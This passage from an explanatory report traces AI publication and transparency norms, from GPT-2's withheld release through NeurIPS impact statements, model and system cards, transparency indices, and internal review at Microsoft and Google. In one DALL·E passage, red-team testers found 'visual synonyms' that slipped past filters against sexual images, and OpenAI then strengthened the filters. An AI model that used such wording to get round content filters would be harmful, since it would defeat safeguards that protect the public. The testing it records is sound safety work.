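OpenAI's view of the delay has since changed. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" from a time when the company expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, called this rewriting history. He said that none of the caution had rested on expecting a sudden jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He feared that OpenAI was setting a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

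Shevlane's interviews mostly support Brundage. Cameron spoke of rapid progress getting faster and of being ready in five years, neither of which requires a sudden jump. Brundage's claim that the process foreshadowed OpenAI's later approach is also fair, although OpenAI didn't announce the staged plan until three months after withholding the model.

In April 2026 Altman wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was obviously "misplaced" in retrospect, but that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems in stages and learning from how people use them. He is probably right about GPT-2 itself. Its weights have been public since 2019, and OpenAI has not reported seeing the harm it feared on any scale.

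The delay could still have been the right decision even though the outcome was harmless. Suppose an immediate release had a 10% chance of leading to a serious disinformation campaign, and the campaign would have done 50 times as much harm as the delay. If the delay was certain to prevent the campaign, it would on average have prevented five times as much harm as it caused (0.1 × 50 = 5), despite a 90% chance of looking silly afterwards.

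The same example also gives the best argument against the delay. If most attackers capable of such a campaign could have trained their own model, the delay might have prevented only one campaign in ten. Its expected benefit would then be half as large as the harm it did. On this view, OpenAI overestimated how much it could achieve alone, and it could have made that mistake even if GPT-2 had been dangerous.

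*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that Clark still thought in 2024 that one could be right about where a technology was heading and wrong about when. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when a technology improves exponentially, developers who refuse to act too early will act too late. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in the same month that Altman published his verdict. This time the company had evidence beforehand, because the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers.

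OpenAI could have made its caution easier to judge by writing down in February 2019 what misuse it expected to see by November if its fears were justified.

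## Did AI researchers agree on when not to publish?

AI researchers never agreed on any kind of result that should stay unpublished. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 partly to get other researchers to rethink how they published. Many debated the question over the next few years, and a leading conference required authors to describe how their work might affect society. By 2023, some leading companies were keeping much of their work secret, at least partly for commercial reasons.

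### Lessons from other fields

The debate began before GPT-2. In February 2017, experts on AI, computer security, drones and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might deliberately misuse AI. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) described AI as a dual-use technology, meaning the same knowledge can serve helpful and harmful ends. Its 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI.

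*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and should warn the people concerned when they can foresee harm. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. It should also bring a wider range of people into the discussion.

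On publication, Brundage and colleagues mostly asked questions. They asked whether researchers should assess the risks of some work before publishing it, whether a company could let customers use a model without giving them its technical details, and whether trusted organisations could share sensitive results only with each other. They stressed the benefits of openness and didn't expect limits on sharing code to stop well-funded attackers, who could steal it.

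The report also warned companies against using fears of misuse as an excuse to protect their competitive position. It said that anyone who restricted publication should explain why in public. It noted that when AI researchers withheld results in 2018, they usually did so to protect intellectual property.

### When does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

Both sides of the debate over GPT-2 soon drew most of their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its delay an experiment in responsible disclosure, while Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who recreated the model, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the comparison could mislead everyone, because software is unusually easy to repair.

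In their framework, publication helps attackers only if they couldn't have found the knowledge themselves but can use it. Moderately capable attackers therefore gain the most. Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, a good defence exists, and they can spread that defence easily.

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose 100 criminal groups could exploit a browser flaw, and 60 of them would find it without help. If nobody publishes the flaw and the manufacturer never notices it, those 60 groups exploit it for a year, for a total of 720 group-months of attacks. If a researcher publishes it, all 100 groups exploit it for a month until a patch is ready. The patch reaches 95% of browsers, so attacks in the remaining 11 months do only 5% as much damage. The total is equivalent to 100 + (100 × 11 × 0.05) = 155 group-months of attacks before the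 patch.

Now suppose the research shows how to imitate anyone's voice, and the numbers of groups are the same. There is nothing to patch, so the best defence is for staff to call back before sending money, which stops a third of the frauds. Publication raises the total from 720 to 100 × 12 × 2/3 = 800. The table also shows what happens if only 10 groups would have made the discovery themselves.

| Damage over a year, in group-months | 60 groups find it anyway | 10 groups find it anyway |
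|---|---|---|
| Either discovery, kept secret | 720 | 120 |
| Browser flaw, published at once | 155 | 155 |
| Browser flaw, published a month after warning the manufacturer | 115 | 65 |
| Voice imitation, published | 800 | 800 |

Warning the manufacturer first is the best policy for the browser flaw in both columns, which is why security researchers do it. No such policy exists for the imitated voice. Shevlane and Dafoe cited a case in which criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect the fake, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms.

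Researchers often say that publishing does no harm because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is reasonable advice for a community that can act together, but less helpful to a single laboratory whose rivals will publish anyway, as OpenAI had found with GPT-2.

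Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so a paper could harm security on balance and still be worth publishing. They also had no measurements to put into their framework, so two researchers could both accept it and still disagree about almost any real paper.

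### The NeurIPS experiment

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran the only experiment across much of the field. In 2020, when it received more than 9,000 submissions, it required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering good and bad consequences for society. The statement could be any length without counting toward the page limit, and authors could instead state that the requirement didn't apply to them.

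The rules on rejection were confusing. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the conference told authors it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but also that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Reviewers could refer a worrying paper to a separate group of ethics reviewers.

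*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of all papers, and a quarter of theory papers, effectively opted out. The average statement was 169 words. Words such as "positive" appeared more often than words such as "negative" (4.6 versus 3.6 per statement), although word counts are a crude measure of what authors thought.

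Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read a random sample of 300 statements. Efficiency came up in 30% of them, bias or fairness in 24% and privacy in 19%. Only 6% discussed effects on the media, such as fake news, which had been OpenAI's main worry about GPT-2. Some authors listed only benefits, and others said their work had no negative effects.

Researchers often put little effort into the statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those had spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% believed that it had not affected the decision on their paper. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The sample was small and self-selected, but the answers are consistent with the short statements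 that Ashurst and colleagues found.

Some authors did take the task seriously. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, had the longest statement, which covered misuse, fairness and energy use in 4,337 words. Several of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis, and few academic groups could spare people for such work.

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. One item was whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. This discussion now counted towards the page limit, though the conference allowed an extra page for it and other new requirements. By 2024 the guidance mentioned restricting access to a model as one way to reduce harm but left the choice to authors, according to the text reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*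 (2024).

One researcher surveyed in 2020 predicted that the statements would become a formality. The checklist in *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) suggests how that can happen. It answers the question on broader impacts with "There is no societal impact of the work performed", a phrase that appears word for word in the guidance printed below the answer. This is only one paper, and the answer may be right, but it gives a reader no way to tell.

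NeurIPS asked authors to describe their work's consequences in papers they had already decided to publish, so even careful statements would not have settled when to withhold research.

### The Partnership on AI's advice

The Partnership on AI was better placed than a conference to influence companies because leading AI developers had founded it. Its 2016 tenets committed members to open research and dialogue on AI's effects, and opposed uses that would violate human rights. But membership is voluntary, and the Partnership cannot make a company follow its advice.

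After two years of workshops and consultations, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made two recommendations to each of three groups.

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Report each paper's contribution, possible consequences and use of computing power; make it normal to discuss consequences |
| Research leaders | Review consequences early in a project; praise people who identify possible harms |
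| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors have considered consequences; set up a separate review for risky papers |

Reporting how much computing power a project used helps other scientists repeat the work, but it also indicates how many attackers could afford to do the same. The Partnership wanted authors' effort to match the size of their contribution, so a small improvement might need only a sentence citing earlier work.

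The separate review came closest to a rule on publication. Experts from several fields would consider whether the authors could publish a risky paper safely, perhaps by removing some details, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. The Partnership warned reviewers not to rely only on the risks authors disclosed, because that would encourage authors to hide the worst ones.

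AI researchers did not agree on what was too risky to publish. The Partnership on AI reported that they disagreed about how to balance openness against harm, and that some thought the consequences of their work weren't their responsibility. It suggested sorting AI research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, but offered only an incomplete list of warning signs, such as research that helps machines impersonate people.

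Biology was also a less settled example than it seemed. A US biosecurity advisory board once recommended removing parts of some research, then changed its mind after seeing a revised manuscript. The Partnership pointed out that nobody knew whether the scientists would have followed the original advice.

### A neutral board

Researchers at Stanford University took up the narrower problem of who should see a powerful model before the public does. OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose instead. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) A developer that picks its own testers can favour its friends, and testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering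 results.

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) worked out a fuller version in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. A developer would announce which model was available, and researchers would submit short proposals explaining what access they needed and how they would manage the risks. At least three members of the board, including the developer, would review each proposal. The board would then recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it. Norms would emerge from these decisions much as they do from court cases, so nobody would have to agree on general rules first.

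The developer would still make the final decision, and the only penalty for ignoring the board would be that everyone would know. This made the plan easier for companies to accept but gave it little power over a company that didn't want scrutiny. Leading developers still largely choose their own outside testers, so the problem the board was meant to solve remains.

### The case for openness

Many researchers thought the field should publish more. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, argued at a Stanford HAI event that developers hold themselves to a higher standard when outsiders can inspect their work, and that people find better solutions faster when they collaborate. Openness also lets other scientists check results and spreads the benefits. The 2021 Stanford report gave the example of languages with little written text, which companies often neglect but others can support by adapting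 a released model.

That report also addressed misuse. It argued that governments and other powerful attackers could probably build their own models, so the harms to weigh were those from people who could use a released model but not make one, such as spammers and students who cheat. It judged that the benefits of release outweighed these harms. That conclusion was plausible for the models of 2021, but it depends on what a moderately capable attacker can do with a model, which changes as models improve.

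*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argued that developers could get some of the scrutiny that open release brings, with less risk. They could offer larger and larger versions through an API and watch how people used them, or give trusted auditors special access before release. These methods help find flaws, but they are less useful to a scientist who wants to alter the model itself or doubts that the company will choose critical auditors.

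In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues called for more attention to marginal risk, the extra risk a release creates, given what people could already do. This is fair, because much of the harm people fear from open models is possible without them. But many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, as with the successive versions of GPT-2.

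### Did commercial secrecy overtake the debate?

By 2022 developers had adopted different release policies. According to Liang and colleagues, Meta and the research group EleutherAI favoured broad release, OpenAI gave the public only API access, and Google and DeepMind had published papers on their largest models without releasing the models. The following year OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size.

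In 2023, the Partnership on AI also shifted its focus from research papers to the release of foundation models. The change suits an industry in which, as the Partnership had noted in 2021, there is often no clear line between publishing research and launching a product. Under the guidance on the Partnership's *Deployment Guidance* website, a company describes its model and how it plans to release it, and receives a list of recommended practices, which are not binding. The Partnership intends to keep updating the guidance as new capabilities and risks appear.

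Publication norms were weak before AI companies became so secretive, so commercial secrecy doesn't fully explain why the norms ended. NeurIPS dropped its separate statement two years before GPT-4, and the Partnership had found no consensus by then either. Secrecy then made the question of when not to publish less relevant to the most advanced models, because their developers were already withholding the details that a cautious reviewer might have wanted to remove.

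Companies withheld details without giving the public explanations that Brundage and colleagues had asked for in 2018. OpenAI cited both competition and safety for GPT-4, but outsiders couldn't tell how much each had mattered. The Partnership had already acknowledged that the two are hard to separate. A company's refusal to show the withheld details to independent researchers who can keep them confidential is one sign that it is protecting its lead, because a company worried only about misuse would have little reason to refuse.

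## How did model documentation become standard practice?

While some AI researchers argued over what to keep secret, others worried that developers explained too little about the work they did share. A programmer could download a face-recognition program without learning whose faces its developers had tested it on. In 2018, two groups of researchers proposed short standard documents, one for every dataset and one for every model. Many developers adopted the idea, but they often left out what their models did badly.

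### Datasheets and model cards

A model learns any gaps and biases in its data. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues compared a biased dataset to a faulty capacitor, which can affect the whole circuit. They cited a test of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

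The researchers took the name "datasheet" from electronics, where every component comes with a document on its test results and recommended uses. The creators of a dataset would answer questions in seven groups:

- Motivation: why they made the dataset and who paid for it.
- Composition: what it contains, what is missing, and whether anyone could identify the people in it.
- Collection: how they gathered the data, how they paid the workers, and whether the people in it consented.
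- Preprocessing: how they cleaned and labelled the data, and whether they kept the original.
- Uses: which tasks it suits and which it doesn't.
- Distribution: who can have it and on what terms.
- Maintenance: who will correct and update it.

Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. They opposed automating the answers because the questions were mainly meant to make people think. They also warned that a datasheet doesn't prove that a dataset contains what its creators claim.

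Gebru also worked on the matching proposal for models, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). The paper proposed a one- to two-page document with nine sections and was presented at a conference in January 2019.

| Section | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model, when, which version it is and what type |
| Intended use | What the model is for, who should use it, and which uses are out of scope |
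| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect how well it works |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why in that way |
| Evaluation data | What data the developer tested it on, and why |
| Training data | What it learned from, or at least how far each group appears in the data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
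| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests to run |

### What an average can hide

The quantitative analyses were the most important part of the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated them with a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other people.

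A developer could easily miss this. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a program labels 1,000 people as smiling, but 50 of them are not. Each cell of the table gives the number of mistakes in one group.

| | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 18 of 450 (4%) | 6 of 150 (4%) | 24 of 600 (4%) |
| **Men** | 14 of 350 (4%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |
| **Everyone** | 32 of 800 (4%) | 18 of 200 (9%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

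The program is wrong about almost a quarter of the older men it labels as smiling. This is hard to see from its average error rate of 5%, or from the separate rates for men (6.5%) and older people (9%), so Mitchell and colleagues asked for results on combinations of groups. They also wanted cards to show how uncertain each figure was. With only 50 older men in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, but even 14% is more than three times the rate for the other groups.

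The card for the real smile detector ruled out using it to judge emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs had recorded only how the faces looked. It also stated that the test data had no information on race or skin type.

A second example card covered a program that rates how toxic online comments are. The first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already discovered. By the fifth version the developers had largely corrected this. Mitchell and colleagues thought that a team that had to publish a card with every release might find such problems earlier.

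### From models to whole systems

In 2018 IBM researchers also proposed FactSheets, modelled on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes that FactSheets were concerned with AI services, which may combine many models and datasets. A separate card for each model might not show a customer how the whole service would behave. The Partnership on AI's ABOUT ML project, which began in 2019, tried to turn the various proposals into common guidance.

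OpenAI faced the same difficulty when it introduced the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022. The risks depended on the model, the filters around it, the rules for users and who could get access. So OpenAI published an early example of a system card, a report on a deployed system's risks, tests and safeguards. The terms weren't settled yet. OpenAI called the document "Risks and Limitations" and journalists called it a model card, but the *DALL·E 3 System Card* cites it at a web address ending in "system-card".

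In the smile detector's card, the developers had mainly warned well-meaning users against unsuitable uses. OpenAI also had to consider people who would use DALL·E 2 to do harm. In a passage that the AI Incident Database quotes, OpenAI warned that without enough safeguards people could make deceptive images, which could change how much people trust images in general.

OpenAI also used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to do this in February 2022, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. Testers of a DALL·E system also found "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones, which got past its filters against sexual images. OpenAI strengthened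 the filters before releasing that system, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

Some safeguards had side effects. OpenAI tried removing sexual images from the training data, partly because they could harm women, and found that the model then produced fewer pictures of women of any kind. OpenAI also acknowledged that even if the preview did no harm itself, it "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in similar technology, a risk that no test of the model could measure. Miles Brundage told Vox that some OpenAI researchers were keen to release DALL·E 2 because others were catching up.

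OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 the following year, and by 2026 it was publishing one for each new image generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes software that screens the written request, then any image the user has supplied, and finally the finished picture before the user sees it. In the card for the next version, OpenAI compares the new model with Images 2.0 and names more convincing deepfakes as a new danger. A buyer could use the original model card to decide whether a model suited a particular job, while these later cards are more useful to someone who wants to know how the company intends to prevent misuse.

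### Which sections do developers fill in?

Most evidence on ordinary model cards comes from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models on the platform as of October 2022 and found that 32,111, or about 43%, had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
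|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model but rarely where it failed. The share of cards with a training section was growing, while the shares with sections on evaluation and limitations were falling. Liang and colleagues identified sections by searching for keywords, so a section could count as filled in even if it contained little of use. When developers reported test results, they tended to give a single figure for the whole test set, the kind of average that hides the older men in the example above.

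Automated tools wrote about 85% of the sections on environmental impact. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automation for datasheets, but for a measurement such as carbon emissions, automation is probably better than leaving the section blank.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later checked 100 Hugging Face cards and found similar results. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and computing requirements, but only about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. About 20% discussed how to understand why the model produces a particular output.

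Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards increase downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, spent about 40 minutes per card writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short ones or none. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using similar models as a comparison group. The new cards had no visible effect in the first and larger of two batches. In the second, downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group saw no significant change. The researchers suggested that Thanksgiving had interfered with the first batch, but the holiday also fell within the second batch's study period. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that cards attract users, and it didn't measure whether people used the models more carefully.

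### Are the leading companies becoming more open?

The largest developers publish much longer documents than most Hugging Face users, but they also choose what to leave out. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, from the sources of their training data to their models' effects on the economy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of all three editions.

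| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies prepared for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies' reports for seven, the researchers' own searches for six |

The fall in 2025 is partly due to changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many of the indicators and raised the standard for several. It also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which shared the lowest score of 14.

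Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The new, harder indicators could easily explain why Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost two to six points, but they are less likely to fully explain the losses of 14 points for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral.

Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorisation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on standard tests of responsible AI.

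IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose almost everything on the list. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do the two companies with the next-highest scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one.

### Does documentation restrain anyone?

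A developer can describe a model's dangers in full and release it anyway. Mitchell and colleagues intended a card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its benefits outweighed its risks, so the card records a decision the developer has already made. OpenAI went ahead with its DALL·E 2 preview even though it wrote that the preview might encourage others to invest more. Of the five parts of a frontier safety framework, a system card can report two, evaluations and protections, and it helps with a third, accountability. But it doesn't have to include a limit or commit the developer to any response.

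The developer also decides what goes into the document. Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training methods, and accepted that some could give only basic facts about their training data. They admitted that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and doubted that any standard would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards.

One argument for documentation is that outside reviewers need it to judge a model. An auditor who finds that a smile detector is wrong about 24% of older men can't say whether this is a serious failure without knowing what the developer built it for and which version is in use. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) uses model cards as the basis for reports that could support certification under European Union rules. A standard format also makes omissions easier to spot. Free Systems' *Model Cards* project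 has turned leading developers' cards into trading cards so that readers can compare models and look for gaps in the safety evidence.

Laws in Europe and California now require some disclosure from developers of advanced models, and Wan and colleagues report that their index influenced the European requirements. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on the index in 2025, but mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies.

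Review does depend on records, but a record restrains a developer only if someone can refuse to proceed without it. Hugging Face had guidelines for model cards in 2022 but still hosted more than 42,000 models without one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule that would allow such a refusal, by barring any training dataset without a datasheet from entering a registry.

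## How did large companies review their own AI before 2023?

By 2019 Microsoft and Google both had internal reviewers who could tell a team to change an AI product or not to build it. The reviewers sometimes rejected projects, for example in facial recognition and credit scoring. But executives kept the final decision. In 2022 Microsoft showed users in India the output of an early version of GPT-4 before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed it.

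### How a project reached Microsoft's reviewers

Microsoft started with Aether, a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts whose name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Horvitz says in *Presentation (2018) on Aether Committee, with slide* that he and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016, though Microsoft dates its launch to 2017. Aether helped write the company's principles and, in 2019, helped set up the Office of Responsible AI, which makes the rules and runs the reviews. Staff called Responsible AI Champs work in engineering and sales teams, where they look for problems and help colleagues assess them.

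Three conditions make a project a "sensitive use", according to Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*:

- It could directly deny someone an important service, such as a loan, a job, housing or healthcare.
- It could create a significant risk of physical, emotional or psychological harm.
- It could significantly restrict someone's rights, such as privacy or freedom of expression.

Microsoft employees had to report any project that met the criteria. In *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program*, Microsoft (2021) wrote that it had trained more than 145,000 employees in the process in 2020 and had handled over 200 cases since July 2019. It did not say how many it had refused.

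### A police request for facial recognition

In one case, a law enforcement agency wanted Microsoft to build a facial recognition system to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around the building. A Microsoft employee reported all three uses. A Champ then gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales team and the customer. Reviewers normally look for an earlier decision on a similar case, but these uses were sensitive enough to go to an Aether working group. Cases the group can't settle can go to the full committee and then to Microsoft's most senior executives.

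The working group refused to support the traffic stops. The system would make mistakes, and neither the technology nor its safeguards were mature enough to prevent harm when it did. A false match at the roadside could lead to a wrongful arrest, and studies had found more errors for women and minorities. The customer dropped the idea. The group allowed a trial inside the prison, on condition that people stayed in control of the system and that the customer trained its staff and consulted Microsoft again before any wider use. Microsoft didn't explain how it had weighed the fact that prisoners can hardly refuse to take part.

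Smith has described what may be the same case, in which Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras.

In June 2022 Microsoft went further and restricted products it was already selling. It announced in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022) that its face analysis service, Azure Face, would lose the features that guessed a person's emotions, gender, age and other attributes. Experts had pointed out that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, and that a facial expression may mean different things in different places. Microsoft also limited facial recognition to approved customers and uses. It had already restricted Custom Neural Voice, which imitates a real person's voice, in the same way after a sensitive-use review.

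### What happened when a product failed its tests?

The June 2022 announcement came with the second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building AI systems. Teams that had tried the 2019 version found it too open-ended and asked for more concrete requirements. Under the new rules, which Microsoft (2022) published, a team had to assess a system's likely effects on people and get its reviewers' approval before development began. It had to update the assessment at least once a year and before each new stage of release. The team also set its own release criteria and tested the system against them.

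Missing those criteria didn't automatically block a release. Suppose a team decides that its speech recogniser's error rates should differ by no more than 3 percentage points between groups of speakers, but finds a gap of 7. Under the fairness rules, the team has to reconsider the design, document any justifiable reasons for the gap that remains, and tell customers about it, but it doesn't have to withhold the product. Similarly, under the rules on human oversight, a team that misses its criteria has to agree a plan with its reviewers for managing the problem until it can fix it. So a refusal depended more on the reviewers' judgement than on a test score.

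In March 2020, academic researchers reported that speech recognition from several technology companies made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft, whose own reviewers had missed the problem, admitted that its testing before release hadn't covered enough of the variety in how people speak, and brought in a sociolinguist to help.

### Google's precedents

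Google set up a review process in 2018 to apply its new AI principles. A responsible innovation team made the initial assessments, senior experts from across the company advised, and a council of executives decided the hardest cases. Google counted more than 100 reviews in the first six months. Most projects passed, but the company held back a general-purpose facial recognition service and changed some research on lip-reading software to make its limits clear.

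Google's reviewers relied on precedents, much as judges do, according to the company's *The AI Principles Review Process*. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes an early case involving a paper on a system that could learn to imitate a new voice from relatively little data. The reviewers let the researchers publish the paper because the method needed better recordings than an impostor could find online, and listeners could still tell the imitation from the real voice. But Google decided not to release the models or the code for training them on arbitrary recordings. This is one of the few documented cases from the period in which a company reviewed the risks of a paper before publication and explained its reasoning.

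Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services, also set a precedent over several years on AI that judges people's creditworthiness. In 2019 one of its committees rejected such a product because it might treat people unfairly by race or gender, and the committee confirmed the decision in 2020. A second committee, which reviewed custom projects for customers, then turned down many similar proposals, and Google Cloud eventually paused all custom work of this kind. The four senior executives on the second committee all had to agree before a project could go ahead. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) also reports that the executive council allowed research on large language models to continue "cautiously", but ruled that Google should not launch one without a full review.

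Google was less strict than Microsoft about who had to request a review. It encouraged any employee to apply, and reviewers also looked through papers and product ideas themselves, but a team that saw nothing wrong with its project might never apply.

### The council that lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on hard cases such as facial recognition. The members listed in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) included a privacy researcher, a philosopher, a former American diplomat and Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council was to meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions, but Google didn't offer its members a vote on any product.

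James's appointment caused an outcry over her views on gay and transgender rights, immigration and the environment. The privacy researcher, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew after four days, and Google employees started a petition the next day, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019). Nearly 2,500 employees signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one*. Google dissolved the council on 4 April and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The dispute was about who should advise Google, and the council ended before anyone could see whether the company would take its advice.

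### An audit in five stages

Committees can only judge what a team tells them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for a company's own auditors to find out more before a product launches. Deborah Raji was then a fellow at the Partnership on AI. Her co-authors, all at Google, included Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on datasheets and model cards.

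One of the paper's two invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

| Stage | What the auditors do | In the photo-booth example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose, the harm it might do and the principles it should meet | The worst outcome seems to be an unhappy customer |
| Mapping | Interview the engineers, record who is responsible for what, and start a list of possible failures | The booth may exclude autistic people, or people whose culture expects a formal pose |
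| Artifact collection | Gather model cards, datasheets and design documents, and note what is missing | Only 22% of the people in the training photographs are over 45 |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity | The system works less well for some groups, and it handles sensitive data about faces |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles, agree on fixes with the engineers and write a report | Retrain on more varied faces, and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on |

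The list of possible failures comes from a method aerospace engineers use to work out how a design could fail and what would follow. It gives the testers specific failures to look for. By the end of the audit, the auditors also have a file of documents from which someone else could reconstruct the main decisions.

With those fixes, Raji and colleagues thought the company could go ahead with the photo booth. Their other example, a tool to predict child abuse, was much harder. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. They thought the company might have to delay or cancel the project.

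Raji and colleagues left open how good a result has to be. If a system is less accurate for one group, for example, auditors need to know how small the gap must be for the product to be acceptable. Safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and Raji and colleagues hoped that people working on ethics could develop something similar. They also acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, which makes independence difficult.

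### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

In late 2020 Gebru and several co-authors, some of them at Google, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. Google checked its researchers' papers before publication, and it told her not to publish this one.

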